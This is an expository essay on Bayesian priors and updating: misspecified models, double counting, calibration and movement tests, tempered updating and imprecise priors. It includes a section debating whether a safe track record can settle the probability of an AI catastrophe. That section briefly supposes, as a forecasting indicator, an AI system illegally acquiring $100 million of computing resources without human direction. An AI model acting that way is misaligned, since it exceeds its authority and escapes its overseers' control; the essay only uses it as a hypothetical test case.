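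The construction adds one very probable hypothesis to an ordinary prior of this type. Under the added hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine, but after a single deviation the agent receives zero reward forever. While the agent follows the routine, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so its probability never changes. If the hypothesis has a probability of 99% and rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent can expect a reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating. It therefore follows the routine as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so.

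The agent can become very good at predicting what happens when it follows the routine, but it learns nothing about the alternatives. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. This happens even though the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability. The invariance theorem for predictions doesn't prevent it, because no similar theorem holds for an agent's actions. Acemoglu and colleagues mention game theory research showing that superstitions can also persist because nobody tests what happens when a superstition is ignored.

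The remedy is to explore deliberately, even when another option looks better. In the earlier example, the learner could try the new option a fixed number of times before comparing the two. The table shows the risk of wrongly rejecting the new option after these trials if it succeeds 90% of the time, and how much the learner would lose by running them if it succeeds only 10% of the time.

| Trials of the new option | Chance that a 90% option looks worse | Average payoffs lost if it is a 10% option |
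|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.75 |
| 20 | less than 1 in 10 million | 7 |

Five trials are worth running for someone who will face the choice hundreds of times, but not for someone who will face it six times.

Exploration is much harder to justify when a mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent with an added exploration rule, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible, whatever programming language its prior uses. But the agent sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because even the best possible performance from inside the trap is poor. Deliberate exploration is therefore a good general rule only where the learner can recover from a bad result. Otherwise, indirect evidence is better, such as other people's experience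 or a small-scale test.

### Can uneventful years settle the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing evidence can't settle the probability of a catastrophe unlike any in the past, such as one caused by AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also says there is little empirical evidence for such estimates. The post goes further, claiming that even an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power couldn't settle the probability from the existing evidence.

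Its author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework leads to roughly the same figure given the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth qualifies, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. For AI, the author argues, another year without a catastrophe fits both a model that predicts one later and a model that predicts none. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the probability of catastrophe depends on the prior, which in turn depends on which futures are simple to describe in each framework.

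The author adds that people may revise their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same new evidence. Suppose an AI system discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person might conclude that AI abilities are growing faster than our control over them, and raise their estimate of the risk. Another might expect the discovery to serve as a warning that leads to better regulation, and lower theirs. As with Nora and Felix, the dispute is about what the evidence means.

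One commenter replied with a thought experiment about intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized meteor heading straight for their planet, which has never suffered a meteor strike. They can predict the result from physics without any precedent. The commenter argued that the same applies to AI, because people on both sides base their forecasts on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. On this view, an ideal reasoner could settle the question with the information already available.

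The author agreed about the meteor but said the aliens know the mechanism, whereas for AI the mechanism is what people disagree about. If a model that ends in catastrophe and one that ends safely predict the present equally well, neither a lot of data nor unlimited computing power can tell them apart.

This answer is valid, but it assumes the point in dispute. Two models can agree about everything observed so far and disagree about the future, as "always 0" and "fifty 0s, then 1s forever" do. But the models people actually hold may not be like this.

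The post also overstates its case in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would never overcome the priors. If one model implies a constant risk of 1% a year and another implies 0.01%, then 30 years without a catastrophe favour the lower-risk model by a factor of only 1.3, but a thousand such years favour it by a factor of about 21,000. The post's claim is true only if the higher-risk model keeps the risk close to zero until some later date or level of AI ability. Some people doubt that years without a catastrophe count as evidence, because nobody could have observed a past catastrophe that killed everyone. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* against the claim that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

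The post's claim about conflicting interpretations also depends on what share of the evidence widens the gap between two people's log odds instead of narrowing it. The post treats this gap as a random walk. Suppose the gap starts at ten steps and each piece of evidence changes it by one. If 45% of the evidence widens the gap, closing it takes 100 pieces on average. If 49% does, it takes 500, and if more than half does, the gap may never close. The post doesn't measure this share, so its conclusion that agreement would come far too late for policy is a guess.

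The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that would come before any catastrophe, and on which way it should change their estimates. One of the post's examples is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human direction. Suppose both sides accept that the chance of such an event is 10% a year if the dangerous model is right and 1% if the safe one is. A single occurrence would then favour the dangerous model by a factor of ten, and 20 years without one would favour the safe model by a factor of about 6.7.

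Whether evidence can tell the hypotheses apart also depends on how the catastrophe is defined. The post argues that no finite record can fully settle whether humanity has *permanently* lost its potential, because humanity could always recover later. That is a good reason to forecast something with a date and a clear test, such as the death of more than a billion people before 2100, but it doesn't show that this narrower question is unanswerable.

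To win the argument, the author would have to show that the models people on each side really hold give nearly the same probability to everything we can observe, including the results of experiments nobody has run yet, and not just that both allow for an uneventful past. The commenter would have to name particular observations and state how probable each model makes them, with figures that both sides accept, rather than just point to how much evidence exists. The commenter has the easier task, since one good experiment would be a start, while the author has to show that no experiment could tell the models apart. Until someone produces likelihoods that both sides accept, neither can claim that the existing evidence has settled the question.

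## Telling a bad prior from bad updating

A Bayesian can end up almost certain of something false even when the evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. The cause may be the prior, including which hypotheses it covers, or the updating. Widening the prior can bring in a true hypothesis that was left out, which more careful arithmetic can't do, but it doesn't correct for counting the same report ten times.

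### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two biases, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts at even odds between them. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 2, and each head multiplies them by 4/7. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

(2 × 4/7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 630,000 to 1

The learner updated correctly and is now almost certain that the bias is 0.4, which is false. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is about 0.020 per toss for a bias of 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7, so the evidence favours 0.4 because it is closer to the truth, though both are wrong.

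Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that this is typical. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses in the prior's support that are closest to the truth, measured by divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many unknowns. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that the closest hypothesis may still give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

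Several hypotheses can also tie for closest to the truth, and then the posterior may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are more than a million to one in favour of 0.8. The learner will later become just as sure of 0.2, much as in Diaconis and Freedman's example of repeated measurements. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single hypothesis, whether or not the model is true.

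A false model can slow learning even when one hypothesis is clearly the best. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, then 0.8 is closer to the truth than 0.2, but 50 tosses still have a 6% chance of favouring 0.2. If the true bias were 0.8, that chance would be about one in two million.

Berk's theorems assume independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, studies the case where each observation depends on earlier ones and every hypothesis is false. In his example, the data are 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Under each of the learner's hypotheses, the next bit depends only on some fixed number of previous bits. None of these hypotheses can be right, because after a long enough run of 1s, those previous bits are all 1s whether the run's length so far is odd or even.

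Shalizi proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth grows most slowly. In the example, hypotheses with long enough memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so the learner's predictions converge to the correct probabilities even though every hypothesis is false. The conditions limit how much weight the prior gives to very flexible hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that the data so far will repeat forever. That hypothesis fits perfectly until the next few observations refute it, but another like it then fits the longer record. If such hypotheses have too much weight, they can dominate the posterior at every stage. Shalizi notes that the acceptable weight depends on the process that produces the data, so conditions on the prior alone don't seem to be enough to guarantee convergence.

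### A small mistake about noise

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment shows how much damage a seemingly minor false assumption can do. They simulated data in which four variables affected an outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. About half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, were "easy" ones in which every variable and the outcome were exactly zero. The other half had ordinary random noise. A Bayesian program then averaged over models that used different numbers of variables, up to 50. All the models falsely assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but one of them had exactly the right four coefficients and also had the smallest divergence from the truth.

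Over 30 runs, the program's squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model until it had around 100 observations. It favoured models with far too many variables and overestimated its accuracy. With up to 100 variables, it took much longer to recover. When the noise really was equally large everywhere, the program did very well, and the extra variables did no harm.

The easy observations hurt even though they lie exactly on the correct line. The regressions in the posterior nearly agree at that point, so their average gives a very sharp and accurate prediction there, and the log loss this saves more than makes up for bad predictions elsewhere. By about 90 observations, the averaged predictions had beaten the best single model's log loss by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the prior and model. Grünwald and van Ommen say that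 ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

They describe the example as "evilly chosen" and say that further research must establish whether anything similar happens with real data. Several non-Bayesian model selection methods also had severe problems with the example. Even so, it shows that a prior can include the right answer to someone's question and still mislead them because of a false assumption about something else.

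### Mistakes in updating

The simplest updating mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten news reports each seem to favour a claim by a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, together they favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten repeat a single source, together they favour it by only 2 to 1. Someone who started at even odds and treated the repeated reports as independent would end up with a credence of 99.9% instead of 67%.

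People can also get individual likelihood ratios wrong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Small overreactions compound when weak evidence keeps arriving. Thirty independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, justify multiplying the odds by about 17, but someone who treats each ratio as 1.3 will multiply them by about 2,600.

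Another mistake is to give too little weight to what one already believed. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that people who do this may become less confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence for it. Suppose someone takes the square root of their prior odds before each update. If they start at 9 to 1 and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, they end at 3 × 2, or 6 to 1, instead of 18 to 1. Each update discounts all earlier evidence again, so their beliefs mostly reflect recent evidence, and even an endless supply of such evidence would leave them at only 4 to 1.

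Evidence can also mislead when someone has selected it. Suppose a friend tosses a coin 100 times and shows you ten of the heads. If you treat them as the first ten tosses, they favour a two-thirds chance of heads over a fair coin by a factor of about 18. But if your friend would have shown you ten heads in either case, the likelihood ratio is very close to 1. The likelihoods should be the probabilities that you would *see* this evidence under each hypothesis, which depend on how it reached you.

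A subtler mistake is to let your prior influence how you read the evidence, and then to use the prior again when you update. The result is sometimes called a trapped prior, because contrary evidence can no longer shift it. This mistake is easy to confuse with legitimate scepticism, in which you trust a source less because it said something improbable. Suppose your credence in a surprising claim is 10%. You are 80% sure that a source is always right, and you think that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The source then reports that the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, your credence in the claim should rise to 50%, and your credence that the source is always right should fall to 44%.

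It would be a mistake to lower your trust to 44% and then use that figure to weigh the same report. Your credence in the claim would then rise only to 22%, because you would have counted its improbability twice. In the extreme case, someone assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to every report from a source that disagrees with them and never changes their mind, even though their prior may have been reasonable. They could avoid this by writing down how probable each possible report is under each hypothesis before they see any.

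Finally, most realistic posteriors are too complicated to calculate exactly, and the approximation may be poor. A common type of program explores the posterior in small random steps. If the posterior has two separate peaks, the program can stay near one and never find the other. The analyst may then blame the prior for a conclusion that the real posterior doesn't support. Running the program from several starting points often exposes the problem.

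### The framed suspect

A bad prior and bad updating can produce almost the same wrong answer. Suppose a detective has two murder suspects, Adam and Ben, and starts at even odds between them. Something belonging to Adam was at the scene, and Adam had a grudge against the victim. Ben has time-stamped receipts from a shop across town. In fact, Ben committed the murder. He picked a victim Adam was known to dislike, planted Adam's belonging and forged the receipts. The table gives illustrative probabilities for the evidence.

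| Evidence | If Adam did it | If Ben did it and framed nobody | If Ben did it and framed Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's belonging at the scene | 20% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Adam's grudge | 50% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Ben's receipts | 20% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| All three | 2% | 0.002% | nearly 100% |

A detective who never considers framing compares the first two columns and concludes, with odds of 1,000 to 1, that Adam did it. The updating is correct, but the prior gave the truth a probability of zero.

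A second detective has a reasonable prior but updates incorrectly. This detective accepts that one killer in 1,000 in Ben's position would frame someone. If Ben is guilty, the probability of finding all three pieces of evidence is then about 0.1%, so the odds that Adam is guilty should be only about 20 to 1. But the detective calculates a likelihood ratio for each piece separately and multiplies them, which gives odds of about 860 to 1. Multiplying the ratios treats the three pieces as independent, when a single decision by Ben to frame Adam could explain them all.

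Asking each detective how often a killer would frame someone else would reveal their mistakes, because the first would answer "never" and the second "about one time in 1,000". Changing the initial odds between Adam and Ben wouldn't reveal either mistake. More evidence that Ben could have faked wouldn't help much, but checking the receipts against the shop's own records would. A third detective who did everything right would still think that Adam was probably guilty, at 20 to 1, so a wrong conclusion can be the result of bad luck rather than bad reasoning.

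### What the tests can detect

The quickest test is to swap the prior for another reasonable one. If the conclusion changes, the data haven't settled the question. If the conclusion stays the same, the analyst has learned only that the choice between these two priors makes little difference. For example, the learner who considered biases of 0.4 and 0.7 would still have ended at 630 to 1 in favour of 0.4 after starting at 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.7. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, replacing the prior on the number of variables with a uniform one did not visibly change the results.

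For a second test, Gelman and Shalizi recommend using the posterior to simulate data sets of the same size as the real one and looking for systematic differences from the real data. If the 0.4 hypothesis were true, 200 tosses would typically give 80 heads, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the chance of 100 or more would be about 0.3%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 over 0.7 have grown to about 10²⁹ to 1, but the misfit is also clearer, with the number of heads more than six standard deviations above what 0.4 predicts.

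Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters that began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data and the fitted model showed that the effect was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers could see that the model was wrong before they had a better one to compare it with.

These checks detect only the kind of misfit that someone looks for. If 200 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, there are 100 heads, exactly the number expected from a fair coin, but there are 199 switches between heads and tails, when about 100 would be expected. A failed check also doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihoods are wrong. Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are sensitive enough.

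Calibration is a third test. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims they give a 90% probability turn out to be true. If only 75 out of 100 such claims were true, and the claims were independent, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But either a bad prior or bad updating can cause poor calibration.

To separate the two causes, the analyst can repeatedly draw a "true" hypothesis at random from the prior, simulate data from it, and calculate the posterior. The prior is correct by construction, so if the updating is correct too, 90% intervals will contain the truth about 90% of the time. If the posterior is shaped like a bell curve and a program makes its intervals half as wide as they should be, they will contain the truth only about 59% of the time. This is a good test of the calculation, but it can't detect a likelihood that is wrong about the real world, because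 the simulated data come from the same likelihood.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proposes a test that requires only a record of a person's credences, not the evidence they saw. Each time a credence changes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)². The uncertainty at a credence of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, the expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

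To see why, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement in a single step. The algebra simplifies to

(2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

A Bayesian's credence is a martingale, so the expected value of *q* is *p*, and the expected value of the whole expression is zero.

For example, suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks their credence that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, the credence falls to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

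Too much movement suggests that someone overreacts to new evidence or neglects their prior. Too little suggests that they underreact or hold too strongly to their prior. A single record is occasionally enough to raise suspicion. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, the total movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Someone who goes from 50% to 80% and then swings eight times between 80% and 30% has passed that limit. No similar limit exists for too little movement in a single record, because a correct credence can approach certainty in tiny steps.

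Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be a stable trait. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test on average, after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

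The test assumes that the starting credence matches the real frequency of the event, so a bad prior can cause a failure even when the updating is sound. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of many events, half of which happen, and then learns the outcomes. Their average movement is 0.41, while their uncertainty falls by only 0.09. They would fail the test badly despite updating correctly. Checking the calibration of people's first forecasts separately helps, because excess movement is much better evidence of bad updating when those forecasts are well calibrated.

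The test can also miss mistakes. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence can pass. So can someone who goes from 50% to 75% whatever they see, because movement equals uncertainty reduction for any step that starts at 50%.

The test is also more informative when it is run on questions that have been resolved. The person who counts one report ten times goes from 50% to 99.9% credence with a total movement of only 0.06, while their uncertainty falls by 0.25, so they appear to move too little. But a report with a likelihood ratio of 2 is wrong a third of the time in a balanced set of such cases. Once the answers are known, the average movement rises to 0.39, which is too much for a 0.25 fall in uncertainty.

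The following table gives a starting point for diagnosis.

| Symptom | Possible causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable prior gives a different answer | Too little data to overcome the prior | Report the answer under each prior |
| The posterior is confident, but simulated data look unlike the real data | The truth is outside the prior, or the likelihoods are wrong | Find which features differ and revise the model |
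| Many reports quickly produce near-certainty | Double counting or selected evidence | Trace each report to its source and ask what went unreported |
| Nothing changes the person's mind | A prior of zero, a trapped prior, or evidence that can't separate the hypotheses | Ask in advance what evidence would change it, and by how much |
| Credences swing back and forth | Overreaction, neglect of the prior, or two equally wrong hypotheses | Compare movement with uncertainty, then check the first forecasts |
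| Intervals miss the truth too often in simulations from the prior | A mistake in the calculation | Check the program and restart it from different points |

### Is conditionalization ever to blame?

Defenders of conditionalization can say that it only works out what the prior already implied. Someone who considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.7 has already committed to being almost certain of 0.4 if 200 tosses produce 100 heads. If they dislike that conclusion, they should have chosen another prior. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, argues that anyone willing to entertain a model outside their current set should enlarge the set and calculate a posterior over all of it.

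Gelman and Shalizi accept that the posterior follows deductively from the prior, the likelihoods and the data, but they object that this leaves out an essential part of learning. They compare a scientist using Bayesian software to an employer whose agent may not serve the employer's interests. The software works as if one of its hypotheses were exactly true, while the scientist is usually sure that none of them is. Conditionalization can't move credence outside the prior's support, so the scientist has to check the results by other means. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) contrasts this approach with the received view of Bayesian modelling as a formal process of induction, and notes that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped.

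They also argue that enlarging the set is often impossible. However many models they write down, they find others they had not thought of. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule requires a probability for the data under that hypothesis, and the choice of probability can change the posterior substantially. They don't think deriving conditionalization from axioms of rationality helps either, since we would still need to know whether following the axioms leads to the truth.

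For the coin, the defenders have a good answer. Ordinary updating would have exposed the mistake, without any separate check, if the learner had kept a thousandth of their credence for a flat prior over all biases. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, they would still favour 0.4 over this alternative by about 95 to 1, but after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they would favour the alternative by about 58,000 to 1.

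This works for the coin because everyone knows what the other possible biases are. In the study of voters, the researchers needed a graph to see which alternative to consider. Gelman and Shalizi therefore seem right about inquiry as a whole, where people must sometimes notice that all their hypotheses are bad. But this doesn't make conditionalization a faulty way to divide credence among the hypotheses someone has. Replacing it wouldn't have solved the problem with the coin, because no rule for dividing credence between biases of 0.4 and 0.7 could have revealed that the coin was fair.

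### Tempered updating

Grünwald and van Ommen do change the rule. In tempered updating, the learner raises the likelihood ratio to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^η

If η is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization. If η is 0, the learner never changes their mind. Values in between give each observation less weight than ordinary conditionalization does.

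For the ten copied reports, a learning rate of 1/10 turns 1,024 into 2, which is correct. Ordinary updating also gives 2 once the person realises that the reports are copies. For the fair coin, a learning rate of 1/2 reduces the odds in favour of 0.4 from 630,000 to about 800. The learner is less overconfident at first, but more tosses will make them just as certain of the same wrong value.

In the regression experiment, tempering worked well. To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen go through the data in order for each candidate value. At each step, they calculate the average log loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. They pick the value with the lowest total. Predicting with one hypothesis at a time removes the advantage that the false model gained by averaging. With tempering, the program needed about twice as many observations as it did when the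 model was correct, which is reasonable because half of the observations contained almost no information. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian standard, the probability of the data, didn't work.

It is hard to say whether tempering corrects the prior or the updating. Suppose someone estimates a quantity from four measurements that average 2. The measurement errors and the prior both have a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is centred at zero. The table shows three ways to make the estimate more cautious.

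| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 1.6 ± 0.45 |
| Tempered updating with η = 1/4 | 1.0 ± 0.71 |
| Ordinary updating, assuming errors twice as large | 1.0 ± 0.71 |
| Ordinary updating, with a prior half as wide | 1.0 ± 0.35 |

In this example, tempering is identical to assuming noisier measurements. It also gives the same estimate as a narrower prior, though with twice the uncertainty. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the estimates also match in a standard type of regression with many variables. In one of their experiments, tempering improved the predictions even though the model was correct, because slower updating compensated for a prior that was too wide and allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

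When a tempered analysis predicts better than an ordinary one, the improvement doesn't show that conditionalization was at fault. If the analyst can find the false assumption, such as treating copied reports as independent or understating measurement errors, correcting it directly is better than tempering. Tempering is most useful when the analyst has good reason to think that the model overstates the evidence but can't tell where. If the model doesn't overstate the evidence, tempering wastes data, because a learning rate of 1/2 doubles the amount needed.

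## What to do when the evidence will stay sparse

Sometimes the calculation shows that the evidence won't overcome the differences between reasonable priors before a decision is due. Careful updating can't fix that, but several other things can help, and most can be combined.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) contains a useful example for comparing them. A food inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for Salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so finding an infected dish makes the odds that the kitchen is careless 20 times higher. Suppose the inspector has time to test only one dish, and it is infected.

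### Using the record of similar cases

The most obvious replacement for a wide prior is the frequency in a reference class, meaning a group of similar cases. But every case belongs to many classes. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Reference class | Share of careless kitchens | Credence after one infected dish |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of the same chain | 1% | 17% |
| All restaurants in the city | 5% | 51% |
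| Restaurants on the same street | 20% | 83% |

The restaurant belongs to all three classes, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to choose one over another. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention base rates as a possible source of priors and note that using them raises this problem.

Narrow classes have few members, so the natural rule of using the narrowest class with a reliable record can make the answer depend on one or two cases. If the chain has 100 branches, its 1% rate comes from a single careless kitchen, and a second one would have raised the inspector's answer from 17% to 29%. A compromise is to use the broad class as a prior and the narrow class as data. If the inspector treats the citywide rate as worth 40 restaurants, two of them careless, and adds the chain's record, the estimated rate is 3 in 140, and the credence after one infected dish is 30%. The figure of 40 should depend on how much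 chains differ from one another, which the inspector may be able to find out.

When no reference class fits well, you can base a prior on what you know about mechanisms. If the restaurant's fridge broke a week ago, that matters more than the average for the street. But people can be wrong about mechanisms, like the geologists who rejected continental drift.

An informed prior is still usually better than a wide one when evidence is sparse. An inspector who started at 50% because they had no opinion would end at 95%, which is higher than any of the three classes supports. The main danger is that sparse evidence won't correct an informed prior that is badly wrong. Anyone who uses one should therefore name the class it is based on and also give the answer for the next most plausible class.

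### Checking whether the decision depends on the prior

The inspector may not need to choose a class. Suppose that closing a careful kitchen costs $10,000 and leaving a careless one open costs $90,000. Closing is then better whenever the credence in carelessness is above 10%, and all three classes give a credence above that. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%, and the chain's record would favor leaving the kitchen open.

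Working backwards from the threshold to the prior at which the decision changes is often easier. A threshold of 10% credence means odds of 1 to 9. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives prior odds of 1 to 180, so the inspector only has to judge whether more than about one kitchen in 180 is careless. With a threshold of 50%, the cutoff is one in 21.

An analyst can compute the answer under several standard priors and report the range. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, considers eight successes in ten trials and asks how probable it is that the true success rate is one half or less. A flat prior gives 3.3% and Jeffreys's rule gives 2.6%. Across all the standard priors Bernard compares, the answer runs from 1.1% to 5.5%. The p-values from ordinary significance tests cover the same range, depending on the rule for ending the experiment and on whether the test counts results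 exactly as extreme as the observed one, so avoiding priors wouldn't have removed the ambiguity. Someone who needs the probability to be below 10% can go ahead, but someone who needs it below 2% can't yet.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which priors are reasonable. Bernard's range covers only priors meant to express ignorance, and a person with good reason to expect a rate of one half would fall well outside it. If the analyst admits enough priors, almost any conclusion will reverse somewhere in the range. So the break-even prior is usually more informative than the range, because readers can compare it with what they know.

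### Looking for evidence that discriminates better

If the decision does depend on the prior, the best remedy is to collect evidence with a larger average log likelihood ratio, which is the divergence *D* used earlier.

Suppose the inspector can either test another dish or check the fridge's temperature records, which have gaps in 90% of careless kitchens and 10% of careful ones. An infected dish is stronger evidence of carelessness than a gap, with a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 9, but only one in five dishes from a careless kitchen is infected. If the kitchen is careless, testing another dish raises the log odds of carelessness by 0.43 on average, while checking the records raises them by 1.76, about as much as testing four dishes. If the kitchen is careful, checking the records lowers the log odds on average by almost as much as testing ten dishes.

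An informative test is pointless if no result would change the decision. If the inspector started from the citywide rate, complete records would lower the credence from 51% to 10.5%. With a threshold of 10% for closing the kitchen, the inspector would close it whatever the records showed, so there is no reason to check them. With a threshold of 50%, checking them could change the decision.

Of these options, only gathering better evidence makes the prior matter less, so it is worth considering first. But a useful test may be too expensive or slow, and people who disagree about what its results would mean will still disagree afterwards.

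### Using a set of priors

Stating a credence as a single number can imply more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of global temperatures rising by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone's credence in this is 0.75, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be 0.7497. Vallinder discusses an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles and another with 100 marbles in unknown proportions. Someone who follows the principle of indifference has a credence of one half in drawing black from either, although they know far more about the first urn.

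A set of priors can represent the difference. The person updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and reports the range of answers, which is a single point for the first urn and an interval for the second. Weatherson wanted such sets to permit modesty about convergence, but they are also a natural choice for anyone with little evidence, although it is hard to decide which priors to include.

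#### Belief inertia

In 2010 the philosopher James Joyce argued that the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. For a coin about which someone knows nothing, that includes every Beta prior. A Beta prior with *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails gives this estimate after *m* heads in *n* tosses:

(*a* + *m*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A prior with 13,000 imaginary heads and 1,000 imaginary tails gives an estimate of 13,500/15,000, or 0.9. Swapping the imaginary heads and tails gives 0.1. However many real tosses there are, the set contains priors with far more imaginary ones, so the estimates still cover everything between 0 and 1, as they did before the first toss. Each prior's estimate would converge to the truth with enough tosses, but the range never narrows because no number of tosses is enough for all the priors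 at once.

This difficulty is called belief inertia, and Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop sets of priors, described it in 1991. Joyce later accepted it, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how the tosses should change their mind.

Vallinder argues that the problem extends beyond odd coins. If the set must contain every prior that the evidence allows, then before any evidence arrives, its priors cover every possible credence in almost any claim. The range then stays as wide as possible unless the evidence logically settles the matter. Asking an expert doesn't help, because someone with this set of priors can't narrow their credence that the expert is reliable. They also can't say which of two claims is more probable in most cases, which Susanna Rinard discussed in 2013. It is better to accept some arbitrary numbers than these consequences.

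Joyce mentioned a possible solution without endorsing it. The set could exclude priors that ignore some interval of biases and priors whose initial estimate is extreme, say below 0.1 or above 0.9. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. A prior with 8,000 imaginary heads and 1,000 imaginary tails meets both conditions, since it starts at 0.89, and after the 1,000 tosses it still gives 0.85. Vallinder suggests instead limiting the ratio between the two imaginary counts. But a limit of nine to one is the same as requiring an initial estimate between 0.1 and 0.9, so the set would still include the same prior.

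Another idea is to discard priors that predicted the data badly. The stubborn prior gave 500 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷³, so few people would object to discarding it. Vallinder objects that such a rule can make the result depend on the order of the evidence, or leave no priors at all. Suppose the rule discards any prior that gave the observed data a probability below 5%. Someone who learns the tosses one at a time will never discard the stubborn prior, because it gives each tail at least an 11% chance. Someone who learns only the total will discard every Beta prior, because none of them gives exactly 500 heads a probability above 2.6%.

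#### Walley's repair

Walley's solution was to fix the total number of imaginary observations, *s*, and let the set of priors include every way of dividing them between heads and tails. After *m* heads in *n* tosses, the estimates of the probability of heads run from *m*/(*n* + *s*) to (*m* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

| Data | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
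| 6 successes in 10 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.87 |
| 60 successes in 100 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.67 |

The range starts as wide as possible and shrinks as data arrive, reaching half its initial width after *s* observations. Bernard recommends an *s* of 1 or 2, partly because 1 is already enough to cover the Bayesian and frequentist answers in the example of eight successes in ten. CRAN's *Package 'imprecise101'*, an add-on for the statistics program R, calculates these ranges and uses 2 by default.

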